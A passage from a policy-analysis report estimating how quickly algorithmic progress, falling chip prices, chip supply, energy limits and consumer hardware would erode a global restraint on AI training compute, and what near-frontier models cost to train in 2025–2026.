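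Gundlach and colleagues attribute 91% of the total gain at the compute frontier of 2025 to these two changes. The older study had estimated the Transformer's gain at only 7.2×, or about a fifth of nine years' progress, and had found no clear slowdown in progress after the Transformer's release. If the new account is right, much of the progress that seemed to come from a steady flow of inventions came from a single one, whose benefit grew as developers used more compute.

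There is little evidence for this at the largest scales. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ FLOP, and below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, but the conclusions extend to 10²³. Over that range, small errors in the exponents produce large errors in the estimate. The first version of the paper put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 6,930×, and a revised version puts it at 3,360×. Few people have tried to optimize very large LSTMs, so the older design may be capable of better performance than it appears to be.

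### Progress at constant compute

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the paper's estimates of algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2025 with and without growth in compute. The case without growth is the more relevant one for a restraint. With the compute that developers actually used, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400-fold, doubling about every 7 months (3.5× per year). At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, it rose only 155-fold, doubling about every 13 months (1.9× per year).

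Even the 155× gain comes almost entirely from the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues credit all the scale-independent changes together with 2.6×, and the Chinchilla recipe doesn't help at this small a scale, which leaves about 60× for the Transformer. That agrees with the curve through the measured values. A developer who already had the Transformer in 2017 and stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP would therefore have gained a factor of 2.6 in eight years, or 13% a year. At that pace, a hundredfold fall in compute takes almost 39 years. Adding the threefold gain from better data, which Gundlach and colleagues take from other studies, raises the yearly figure to about 30% and shortens the time to 18 years.

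These rates are far below the ones in the table, and a defector during a restraint would start from the Transformer or something better. Gundlach and colleagues also find that the measured rate depends on the baseline. A series of ever larger modern models shows algorithmic progress of 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but none when compared with ordinary Transformers.

But 10¹⁸ FLOP is a very small run, about forty minutes on one chip. Matching the starting frontier would have taken a defector perhaps 10²⁶ FLOP with the old methods. At that scale, the next invention like the Transformer could cut the compute needed by a factor of thousands at once. The defector would get nearly all of that reduction, because its size depends on how much compute the old method needed to reach the target. Freezing compute would stop the savings from existing algorithms from growing, but a new algorithm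 could still bring the full savings possible at the frozen scale.

Forethought argues that the finding could move forecasts in either direction. It lowers the estimate of past progress at constant compute, so if the future resembles the past, progress after a freeze should be slower than people thought. But it also gives a reason to doubt that resemblance. If each scale of compute makes a different set of inventions worthwhile, the small number found at 10¹⁸ FLOP is weak evidence of how many remain to be found at 10²⁷. Researchers have worked at the largest scales for only a few years, and a freeze would give them plenty of time to explore the scale at which it left them.

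There is also some evidence that the paper understates how much the gains depend on scale. The largest gain it treats as independent of scale is 2×, from mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only some of their weights for each token. Forethought cites two later papers that found larger gains from these models, one of 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other of 20× at 10²⁰ FLOP, and in both papers the gain grows with compute. The newest training methods, in which models learn by trial and error to reason before answering, seem to work badly on small models, though nobody has measured a clean relationship with scale.

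This affects the choice between freezing the leaders and letting them advance slowly. Slow advance keeps the defenders ahead, but it usually means larger runs, which make scale-dependent inventions easy to notice. Forethought says that at 2026 levels of compute, even a badly built Transformer would beat an LSTM by a factor of about 100, so researchers would soon have noticed it. Forethought therefore doubts plans such as *AI 2040*, which would raise the largest runs from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while slowing research on algorithms. By the same reasoning, a hard cap on run size would work better than earlier estimates implied, and the case for also banning research would be weaker.

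### Discovery with few chips

A cap on training runs slows algorithmic progress only if researchers need large runs to make discoveries. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined how much compute past discoveries had needed. He listed 36 inventions used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he added up the compute used for the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted the speed of the hardware.

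About half of the 36 inventions would have been possible under a cap equal to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, and about half would have been possible on eight H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres. Nine needed almost no compute, mostly because they rearranged a calculation without changing its result, so nobody had to train a whole model to check them. Some of the nine still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a way of spreading a model over many machines, needed hardware equal to about fifty H100s but hardly any total computation, so a limit on chips could have prevented it even though a limit on FLOP would not have. Barnett concludes that caps on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

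The study counts all inventions equally, and most of the 36 are probably small. Weighting them by value makes the result worse for a restraint, because a very strict cap would have allowed the Transformer, the most valuable invention of the period by the measurements above. The experiments behind it took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on eight chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100.

Some algorithmic advances help little until models grow. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which saves memory but offered little on the small models of 2019 and became important only with larger ones. His team at the University of Chicago tested several techniques on a model with 165 million weights. Three that help at every scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5×, while he estimates gains of 10 to 50 times or more from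 the best compute-dependent techniques. One of the three saves time without reducing the number of operations, which may be why his figure is higher than that of Gundlach and colleagues for similar changes. He expects limits on hardware to slow the discovery of the big advances without stopping the small ones.

Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how AI might speed up its own development, has objected that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that progress did not slow as very large runs became rarer. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading laboratory now uses dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is more than most outsiders have. Both could be right, depending on where a cap is set. A cap at the level of today's mid-sized experiments would leave discovery largely intact, but a cap of eight chips would make it much harder to tell a promising idea from a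 useless one.

The compute used to develop new inventions has also been rising. Among the inventions on Barnett's list that needed a significant amount, it grew about 2.5-fold a year, and at that rate the typical one would take 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. If this is because easy ideas are running out, a fixed cap would allow a smaller share of new inventions each year, and progress would fade. But researchers may simply be using whatever compute they have. Barnett thinks his method overstates the effect of caps in one respect, since people with less compute would plan their experiments more carefully, and understates it in another, since published papers leave out failed attempts and the later work of checking that an invention holds up at scale.

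Scarce compute could also steer researchers towards the inventions that would help a defector most. A contributor to the discussion of *Revisiting algorithmic progress* noted that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods on small ones, and that few people have had a reason to get the most out of small budgets. A cap would give thousands of people that reason. Barnett thinks it plausible that strong caps would shift research towards inventions that take few resources to develop and are most useful for systems trained with little compute.

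### When compute grows more slowly

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reaches a conclusion much more favourable to a restraint. It uses the time horizon, a measure from the AI evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take skilled people. Both time horizons and compute grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In the paper's model, investment in compute also produces better algorithms. From this and the two trends, the paper derives that the growth of time horizons must be proportional to the growth of compute.

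If the growth rate of compute halves, time horizons take twice as long to double. Under OpenAI's own projection of its compute, models would reach one-month tasks at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend suggests. An earlier METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), predicted a milder effect, with compute limits slowing progress "somewhat" and more investment in algorithms making up part of the loss.

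Taken literally, proportionality means that capability stops rising when compute stops growing. Algorithms would then have stopped improving too, so the compute needed to match the starting frontier would no longer fall, which contradicts Barnett's conclusion. But a complete stop is far from anything that happened between 2019 and 2025. Compute grew and algorithms improved together throughout that period, so the record is not evidence of what either would do alone. Whitfill and colleagues describe their additional experimental evidence as limited.

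Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the researchers measure different quantities. Gundlach and colleagues measure how much an invention is worth at a given scale, Barnett measures how much compute its inventors used, and Whitfill and colleagues measure how fast the best models improve. The Transformer fits all three accounts. It took little compute to find but a great deal to exploit, and it made the best models improve quickly while compute was growing. The accounts do conflict over what happens to discovery when large experiments end. Gundlach and colleagues think limits on compute may slow discovery substantially, while Barnett thinks only very tight limits would.

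A recent observation by Epoch AI suggests that progress doesn't depend so closely on the size of training runs. Capabilities improved over the preceding year without much growth in training compute, and Epoch AI thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do. People can improve data without a large data centre, by selecting texts more carefully or writing better exercises. After a freeze, the compute needed might therefore fall each year by closer to a factor of 2 than the 13% that the Transformer experiments suggest. With a factor of 2, a hundredfold fall takes less than seven years.

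### Research by AI systems

All these estimates describe research that people directed, but a long reflection would begin with AI systems that can do much of that research. In a 2025 paper, METR named compute and researcher time as the main inputs to AI research, and expected AI systems to automate a substantial part of the work once their time horizon reached tens of hours. The systems that MacAskill wants to use for moral philosophy during the long reflection would presumably be well past that point. If the restraint also lets them work on algorithms, researcher time would no longer be scarce.

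Epoch AI explains what could follow using a number called the returns to software research. Put simply, this is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when research effort doubles. More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones, and these improve the software again. Suppose the number is 0.7. A first doubling of effort brings 0.7 of a doubling in efficiency, which raises effort by the same amount and brings another 0.49, then 0.34, and so on. The gains shrink toward zero and total about 2.3 doublings, or a fivefold increase. If the number is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and researchers call this a software intelligence explosion because efficiency rises faster and faster until something else limits it.

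Published estimates of the returns to research effort lie on both sides of 1, with wide uncertainty. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argue that these estimates use too low a figure for past progress, 3× a year, and that a higher figure would make an explosion more likely. Scale dependence would make one less likely. If past gains came largely from growing compute, research effort contributed less to them, and AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would achieve less. Epoch AI considers the net effect unclear. Whitfill and colleagues assume that no explosion occurs, so their seven-year delay would not apply if one did.

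During a restraint, AI-driven progress in algorithms could reduce training costs a good deal even if it eventually died out. AI researchers might get around a shortage of chips by choosing experiments better. Forethought observes that large experiments reduce the need for research taste, the ability to guess which ideas will work, because a good scale-dependent algorithm outperforms the alternatives by so much that even a crude test can detect it. Under a tight cap on compute, taste becomes more valuable, and capable AI systems could supply a lot of it. They could also read every published paper, test thousands of ideas on small models and use theory to predict which ones should improve with scale. Josephson thinks the pace of AI-driven progress will depend mostly on how easily such systems can find compute-dependent advances, which are rare and hard to verify.

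Permitted systems could also improve the training data. A model that writes explanations, solves exercises and checks the answers produces the kind of material that has recently saved so much compute. Ordinary use creates large amounts of this material, and a defector could collect it without asking any system to do AI research.

A discovery reduces the compute a defector needs only if the defector learns of it. Discoveries that the leaders' AI systems make in closed laboratories may stay secret for years, though a thief or a departing employee could leak any of them. A defector could also run its own AI researchers, using older models whose weights were public before the restraint began. These would be weaker than the leaders' systems, and the defector would have to divide its chips between running them and testing their ideas.

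If the permitted AI systems had built-in limits to keep them from working on training methods, those limits would be easiest to apply to large training experiments, which are easy to recognize. They would be hard to apply to work like the nine inventions on Barnett's list that needed almost no compute. Several of these were faster ways to do an existing calculation, and an AI system might find another such method while speeding up a weather model.

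## Chip prices, chip supply and physical limits

Better algorithms reduce the number of operations a defector needs, and better chips reduce the price of each one. Pilz and colleagues report that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) found a doubling time of 2.1 years (range 1.6 to 2.9) for machine learning chips and 2.5 years for graphics chips in general.

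The newest estimate of the rate is a little higher. Epoch AI divided the total computing power of the AI chips that buyers acquired in each quarter by what they paid, in constant 2025 dollars. From early 2023 to the end of 2025, computing power per dollar rose by 49% a year (the 90% range is 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. At that rate, chips alone would make a fixed training run a hundred times cheaper in 11.5 years, compared with 14 years at the older rate.

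Most of this gain came after mid-2024, when price-performance roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Before that, it rose by only 6% a year. Three years of data with a single jump are not enough to show that the trend has sped up. But the rate was also about 49% a year over the nine years between Nvidia's P100 in 2016 and its GB300 in 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did and performs about 200 times as many operations, so each dollar buys 37 times as much.

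The average covers very different prices. In late 2025, Google's TPU v6e provided 5.9 times as much computing power per dollar as Nvidia's H100, and Nvidia's GB300 provided 2.3 times as much as the H100. Part of the difference is profit, because Epoch AI counts Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's at what customers pay Nvidia. A small group would have to pay Nvidia's margin, which a state could avoid by making its own chips.

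### Where the gains come from

Smaller transistors use less energy each time they switch and let engineers fit more circuits on a chip. Lower precision means storing numbers with fewer digits. A circuit that multiplies 16-bit numbers takes up much less space than one for 32-bit numbers, so a chip can hold more of them, and language models tolerate the rounding errors. Specialised design devotes more of the chip to multiplying large tables of numbers, the calculation that dominates AI training. Nvidia calls the units that do this tensor cores.

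Three Nvidia chips from Epoch AI's list show how much of the improvement came from shorter numbers and tensor cores.

| Chip | Year | 32-bit operations a second, ordinary circuits | 16-bit operations a second, tensor cores |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 1.6 × 10¹³ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| H100 | 2022 | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 8.0 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |

Over eight years, the ordinary circuits became five times as fast and the tensor cores about 21 times as fast. Smaller transistors account for only part of the fivefold gain, since Blackwell chips also join two large pieces of silicon into one processor. Epoch AI estimates that, across many chips, tensor cores and shorter number formats account for about half of the improvement since they appeared. It estimates the underlying rise in speed at about 20% a year in one analysis and 36% a year in another.

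Gains from shorter numbers will run out. Developers have gone from 32 bits to 16 and 8, and are trying 4, which leaves only two more halvings before a number is a single bit. Epoch AI's 49% figure excludes these savings, because Epoch AI multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. A developer who learns to train with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones can therefore gain up to a factor of two on top of the trend.

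The memory on AI chips has improved more slowly than their arithmetic speed. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years, while the amount of memory and the rate at which chips can read it doubled about every four. After ten years at those rates, a chip would calculate 20 times as fast but read its memory only about six times as fast, so it would spend more time waiting for data. Developers typically achieve between 20% and 70% of a chip's advertised speed in training. If that share falls, the cost of a training run falls more slowly than the price per unit of advertised speed.

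### Why prices rose in 2026

Epoch AI's series ends in 2025, before a memory shortage raised the price of computing even though chips kept improving. AI chips need large amounts of fast memory, and three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make most of it. According to TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets*, worldwide sales revenue from DRAM, the main working memory in computers, was 369% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but the amount shipped rose only about 4%, so the average price rose about 4.5-fold. The price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026.

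Manufacturers could not respond quickly. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*, attributes the delay partly to increasingly complex manufacturing. Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips* cites a forecast that DRAM capacity will grow by 50% between 2026 and 2028. Ganglani (2026) reports in *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* that SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, but the company profits from that expectation. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, cited by TechRadar, expects new supply to end the boom in late 2027 or 2028, as it has ended earlier booms.

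The rent for AI chips rose too. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* gives increases between January and October 2026 of 160% for the H200 and 35% for the older H100. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), a Russian report on the same data, gives 143% and 54%. Both reports' data came through Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm. The price level is also uncertain. In mid-October an H100 cost $2.74 an hour in transactions but $3.53 in advertised offers, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that the rental company Nebius raised its price from $3.85 to $4.50. DeepSeek-V3's final run would cost $5.6 million at the assumed $2 an hour, $7.6 million at the transaction price and $12.5 million at Nebius's new price.

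The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive*, argues that chip prices have further to rise. Revenue at the AI company Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year, while the computing power of leading laboratories grew threefold. If both trends continued, the laboratories would have to earn much higher profit margins, use a larger share of their chips to serve customers, or pay more for chips. Patel thinks the margins required are implausible and that the laboratories do not want to take chips away from training, which leaves higher chip prices. He adds that if an H100 could run a software engineer as good as a human one, it would do work worth over $250,000 a year, about 15 times what it then cost to rent. At October's price of $2.74 an hour, the ratio would be about ten.

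A reader replied on the Dwarkesh Podcast site that Patel confuses value with price, since competition should push the rent of a chip toward the cost of the next-best alternative, whatever the chip's work is worth. This is a good objection for the long run, when companies can build more factories. But while the number of chips is nearly fixed, it is mainly the buyers who compete, bidding until only the most valuable uses remain. Patel himself expects computing to become cheap again eventually.

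A lasting tenfold rise in rents would delay the access effect by just under six years if chips improved by 49% a year, and by less than two years if algorithms also improved 2.8-fold a year.

### Demand for chips during a restraint

Demand would depend on the level of capability at which the restraint stopped progress. In an essay on whether better algorithms reduce spending on computing, Epoch AI notes that American spending on computers rose to about 1% of the economy by 2000 and then shrank as a share of it, even though computing kept getting cheaper. People who already had a computer and a telephone gained little from a second one. Spending on AI could follow the same course if AI stalled at the level of a good chatbot. If AI could do most human work, businesses would have reason to spend about as much on it as they do on wages, which make up about 60% of the American economy, compared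 with about 0.6% for all computing hardware.

A long reflection would begin with very capable systems, so the second case seems more likely. Demand for running permitted models could then keep chips expensive for years. But a cap on training would also free chips for other uses. Patel estimates that leading laboratories use about half of their computing power to serve customers, and most of the rest goes to training and research. If a restraint suddenly stopped the largest runs, the owners of those chips would look for other customers, and prices might drop at the time when the authorities most wanted them to stay high.

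High prices also pay for new factories. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* roughly estimates that demand for AI output was growing tenfold a year, faster than supply could grow. Such strong demand gives manufacturers a strong reason to expand. A shortage might therefore protect a restraint for a few years, but it could do so for decades only if governments also stopped manufacturers from building new factories.

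### Who can make the chips

Governments would have few places to watch. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the leading AI processors, including those that Nvidia and Google design. It prints the finest circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which project patterns onto silicon using light of a very short wavelength. Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells these machines.

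Dylan Patel, who heads the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, has argued that these machines will become the tightest limit on AI computing. According to *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), a summary of an interview with him, ASML makes about 70 a year and will make about 100 a year by 2030, and it takes 3.5 of them to produce a gigawatt's worth of AI chips a year. StationLM's summary with the same title (2026) gives his ceiling for 2030 as 200 gigawatts a year, which would take about 700 machines. If these figures are right, inspectors could in principle list every machine.

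Control of EUV machines would not stop all production of AI chips, however. TSMC made Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip of 2020, without EUV machines, and the A100 performs about a third as many 16-bit operations a second as the H100. China cannot buy EUV machines, yet Epoch AI lists Huawei's Ascend 920 of 2025 at 9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, close to the H100's rate. Chips made with older machines cost more to produce and use more power, which a wealthy state could accept. A small group couldn't build a chip factory, with or without EUV machines, and would have to get its chips from someone who had built one.

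### Three futures for the supply of chips

Chip production could keep growing during the restraint, continue at a fixed level, or end altogether.

At present it is growing very fast. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been rising 2.5-fold a year. Dwarkesh Patel, who puts the growth in the laboratories' computing power at about threefold, breaks it down as follows:

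1.4 (better chips) × 1.2 (new factories) × 1.8 (factory capacity taken from other products) ≈ 3

The last factor is temporary, because he expects AI to use 86% of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity by the end of 2027, up from 60%, leaving little more to take. The first two factors alone give growth of 1.7-fold a year. Expansion also slows as projects get larger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two years, and the biggest data centres take several. Even so, if price-performance kept rising by 49% a year, the cost of an operation would fall almost 3,000-fold in twenty years.

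If production were frozen or ended, supply would depend on how long chips last. Companies usually write them off over six years, but mostly because newer chips make them uncompetitive. Six-year-old A100s rented for more in October 2026 than in January, and the V100, released in 2017, can still run some medium-sized language models.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives unusually detailed data on hardware faults at Meta. During 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s, faulty processors interrupted the run 148 times and faulty processor memory 72 times. If each of these faults had destroyed a chip, about 9% of the chips would have failed in a year at that rate. The true loss was probably lower, because a restart or repair can fix many such faults. But these chips were new, and chips may fail more often as their materials wear out.

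A freeze on production would not freeze the number of chips. Epoch AI's spending and price figures imply that buyers acquired computing power equal to about 22 million H100s between 2023 and 2025, including 5.4 million in the last quarter alone. If factories kept producing at that last rate, about 21.5 million a year, the stock would grow until as many chips failed each year as the factories made:

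final stock = yearly production ÷ yearly loss rate = 21.5 million ÷ 0.09 ≈ 240 million

The stock would end up about eleven times as large as the number sold in those three years. Chips would probably also become cheaper to use, even if nobody improved them, because an owner who expects no better model can keep one until it breaks. Spread over an average life of eleven years, a $26,000 chip costs 27 cents an hour, plus about 7 cents for electricity. Even if buildings, networks and interest doubled that total, it would be a quarter of the rent in October 2026.

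Ending production is the only one of the three options that reduces the stock. With no replacements,

chips left after t years = chips at the start × (1 − yearly loss rate)ᵗ

The table starts with 20 million H100-equivalents and shows how many would still work at three loss rates.

| Years without production | 3% lost a year | 9% lost a year | 20% lost a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 million | 20 million | 20 million |
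| 10 | 14.7 million | 7.8 million | 2.1 million |
| 20 | 10.9 million | 3.0 million | 230,000 |
| 50 | 4.4 million | 180,000 | 285 |
| 100 | 950,000 | 1,600 | 0 |

A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest today, takes around 7,900 H100s for a year if each performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At a 9% loss rate, the chips still working after fifty years could do more than twenty such runs a year. If better algorithms had by then cut the compute needed a hundredfold, a year-long run would take only 79 chips, fewer than the 285 left in the last column.

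These loss rates apply to chips in constant use. A defector could keep chips switched off in a dry room, where they would age much more slowly, and repair broken machines with parts from others. Dismantling the chip factories would therefore work slowly unless the authorities also collected existing chips.

### Consumer hardware

Collecting specialised AI chips would still leave the graphics cards in gaming computers. Nvidia's RTX 4090, which went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, has a peak speed of 3.3 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second, slightly more than that of the A100, the best data-centre chip of 2020. It is a third as fast as an H100 at about a sixteenth of the price. A consumer card from AMD ranked first in Epoch AI's 2023 comparison of 32-bit operations per dollar.

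Training a large model on such cards is much harder than these figures suggest, because the chips in a training run constantly exchange results. H100s can do this at 900 gigabytes a second through special links, about seven times as fast as the standard connection that consumer cards use. An RTX 4090 also has only 24 gigabytes of memory, compared with the H100's 80, so a developer has to spread a model over more cards, which increases the traffic between them. Researchers are finding ways to reduce this traffic. In 2023, Google DeepMind used its DiLoCo method to train a small language model on eight separate groups of chips that communicated 500 times less than usual, with no loss of quality.

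Suppose a defector gets 10¹⁴ useful operations a second from each RTX 4090, or 30% of its peak. A thousand cards would take about four months to perform 10²⁴ FLOP. They would cost $1.6 million new, not counting the computers needed to run them. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need 100,000 cards for the same four months, and a purchase of that size would be hard to hide.

A freeze on AI chips alone would also let production of consumer hardware continue. Manufacturers shipped 62.7 million personal computers in the third quarter of 2026, even after the memory shortage had cut sales. At that rate, if one in a hundred contained a card like the RTX 4090, those cards would add the equivalent of about 800,000 H100s every year. Cutting off this supply would require limiting the speed of ordinary computers or stopping large numbers of them from working together, which would affect far more people than a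 rule about data centres.

### Energy limits

If chips kept improving by 49% a year for a century, an operation would cost about 2 × 10¹⁷ times less. The economist William Nordhaus, whom Epoch AI cites, found that the price of computing had already fallen more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. But every operation uses some energy, and physics limits how far that energy use can fall.

An H100 draws about 700 watts, so at 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second it performs about 6 × 10¹¹ operations per joule. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $5 million. Renting the chips for the same run at $2.74 an hour each would cost about $190 million. Electricity is therefore a small part of the cost today, but its share would grow if chips got much cheaper.

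Nearly all current processors use CMOS, in which transistors store and move electric charge to represent ones and zeros. Switching a transistor has to use enough energy for the signal to stand out from random heat motion, and the wires between transistors use energy too. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated from these losses that CMOS chips could become roughly 200 times as efficient as the ones in use then. Their estimate is for 4-bit operations and is quite uncertain. If it also held for training, the electricity for the 10²⁶ FLOP run would cost about $25,000.

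The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every three years, according to Epoch AI's 2023 study. At that pace, a 200-fold improvement would take 23 years. A restraint that reduced chip sales would leave less money for research and might stretch this to many decades. Present chip technology could still reach its limits during a restraint of several centuries. After that, only a different technology, cheaper manufacturing or better algorithms would lower the cost of training much further.

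For a different technology, the relevant limit is one that the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least

E = k × T × ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, this comes to 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At its peak speed, an H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules for a 16-bit operation, or some 250 million times as much. The comparison exaggerates the room for improvement, because a single operation erases many bits. If it erases a thousand, the remaining gap is a factor of 250,000. The limit applies only to erasure, so a computer that never discarded information could in theory use even less energy, although nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

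### The brain as a benchmark

The energy limits determine how cheap an operation could become, but the cost of a capable model also depends on how many operations it needs. The human brain is the best evidence that a very capable system can learn with far fewer operations than today's largest models use.

Joseph Carlsmith examined the brain's computing power in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). One of his methods starts from the connections between brain cells. The brain has about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ of them, each passes on a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second, and imitating the effect of a signal might take 1 to 100 operations. Multiplying the low figures together gives 10¹³ operations a second, and the high ones give 10¹⁷. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ a second would be enough to match what the brain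 can do. A person of about thirty has lived for 10⁹ seconds, so a human upbringing takes roughly

10¹⁵ operations a second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ operations

That many operations would cost about $1.9 million on rented H100s at $2.74 an hour. With Carlsmith's range for the brain, the cost could be anywhere from $19,000 to $190 million, and he did not rule out values outside his range.

Developers have already passed this figure of 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as many operations to train and the largest runs take a hundred times as many, yet these models still need far more text than any person reads. Either the brain does more than 10¹⁵ operations a second, or its way of learning is much better than the models' way. In the second case, algorithms could still improve a great deal. Training could also take less computing than the brain does, since evolution had to work with cells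 and a small energy supply. AlphaFold, for example, predicts the shapes of proteins better than any person after far less than 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

A common objection is that the calculation leaves out evolution. Hundreds of millions of years of selection shaped the structure, instincts and way of learning that a baby's brain starts with. In a 2020 draft report on forecasting AI, Ajeya Cotra estimated that nervous systems performed about 10⁴¹ operations over the course of evolution, 10¹⁷ times the figure for one upbringing. If a developer had to repeat evolution's search, no defector or government could afford it.

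But a developer might need only the result of the search. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information, and only part of it concerns the brain, so whatever evolution discovered about learning fits into a fairly small file. Human researchers also search with more foresight than natural selection. Evolution resembles the research before a final training run, and 10²⁴ operations resembles the run. A defector could train a model with so few operations only after somebody had found a learning method as good as the brain's, and nobody knows how much research that would take.

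## When states, firms and small groups could afford it

Developers can get close to the frontier without matching the brain's way of learning. In 2026, companies in China and France were already training models that trailed the best ones by months, on a small fraction of the budgets of the largest American laboratories.

### Who trains near the frontier today

The Paris company Mistral launched Mistral Large 4 in October 2026 and released the weights later that month. It trained the model from scratch in about two months on 4,000 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). That is 5.8 million chip-hours, which would cost about $16 million at October's price for the older H100 ($2.74 an hour) and more at Blackwell prices. Mistral thinks its Chinese competitors use two to three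 times as many chips, according to Punto Informatico's *Mistral Large 4, il modello AI con cui l'Europa sfida USA*. Investors had just valued the company at €21 billion, around a thousand times the cost of the run.

Several Chinese models that anyone can download score higher than Mistral's Large 4. Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* lists results on an index that combines many tests. Xiaomi, better known for its phones, scored 46, Z.ai 45, Moonshot 44 and DeepSeek 39. Mistral scored 38, the best result from outside the United States and China. A smaller Z.ai model scored 42 with 18 billion active weights, compared with roughly 50 billion for Mistral's, so know-how matters as well as money.

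*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) reports 49 billion active weights and 33 trillion training tokens for the larger of two models. At six operations per active weight per token, training took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That would cost about $18 million if each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and cost $2.74 an hour. DeepSeek judges that its model's reasoning is 3 to 6 months behind the frontier.

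A year of research costs far more than one training run. According to Denain and Wu, MiniMax spent $141 million on computing for research and development in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June. By comparison, Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion of computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. A few hundred million dollars a year was therefore enough to avoid falling far behind companies that spent many billions.

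The next table gives Epoch AI's estimates of training compute and its capability scores, which also combine many tests. The costs use the same assumptions as the DeepSeek estimate above.

| Model | Country | Release | Training FLOP | Cost of computing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | $126 million | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | $11 million | 148.2 |
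| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ (speculative) | $951 million | 147.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 146.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ (speculative) | $29 million | 144.9 |
| GLM-4.7 | China | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | $8 million | 144.6 |

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, less than seven months later and with about an eighty-sixth of the compute. Algorithmic progress of 3× a year would explain less than a factor of two over that time. Much of the rest may be waste by xAI, since Epoch AI thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size. Moonshot may also have had help, since Anthropic has accused it, DeepSeek and MiniMax of training on answers from Anthropic's model Claude. The scores also have error margins of several points. Kimi K2.5 used about an eleventh of the compute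 of GPT-5, which scored slightly higher.

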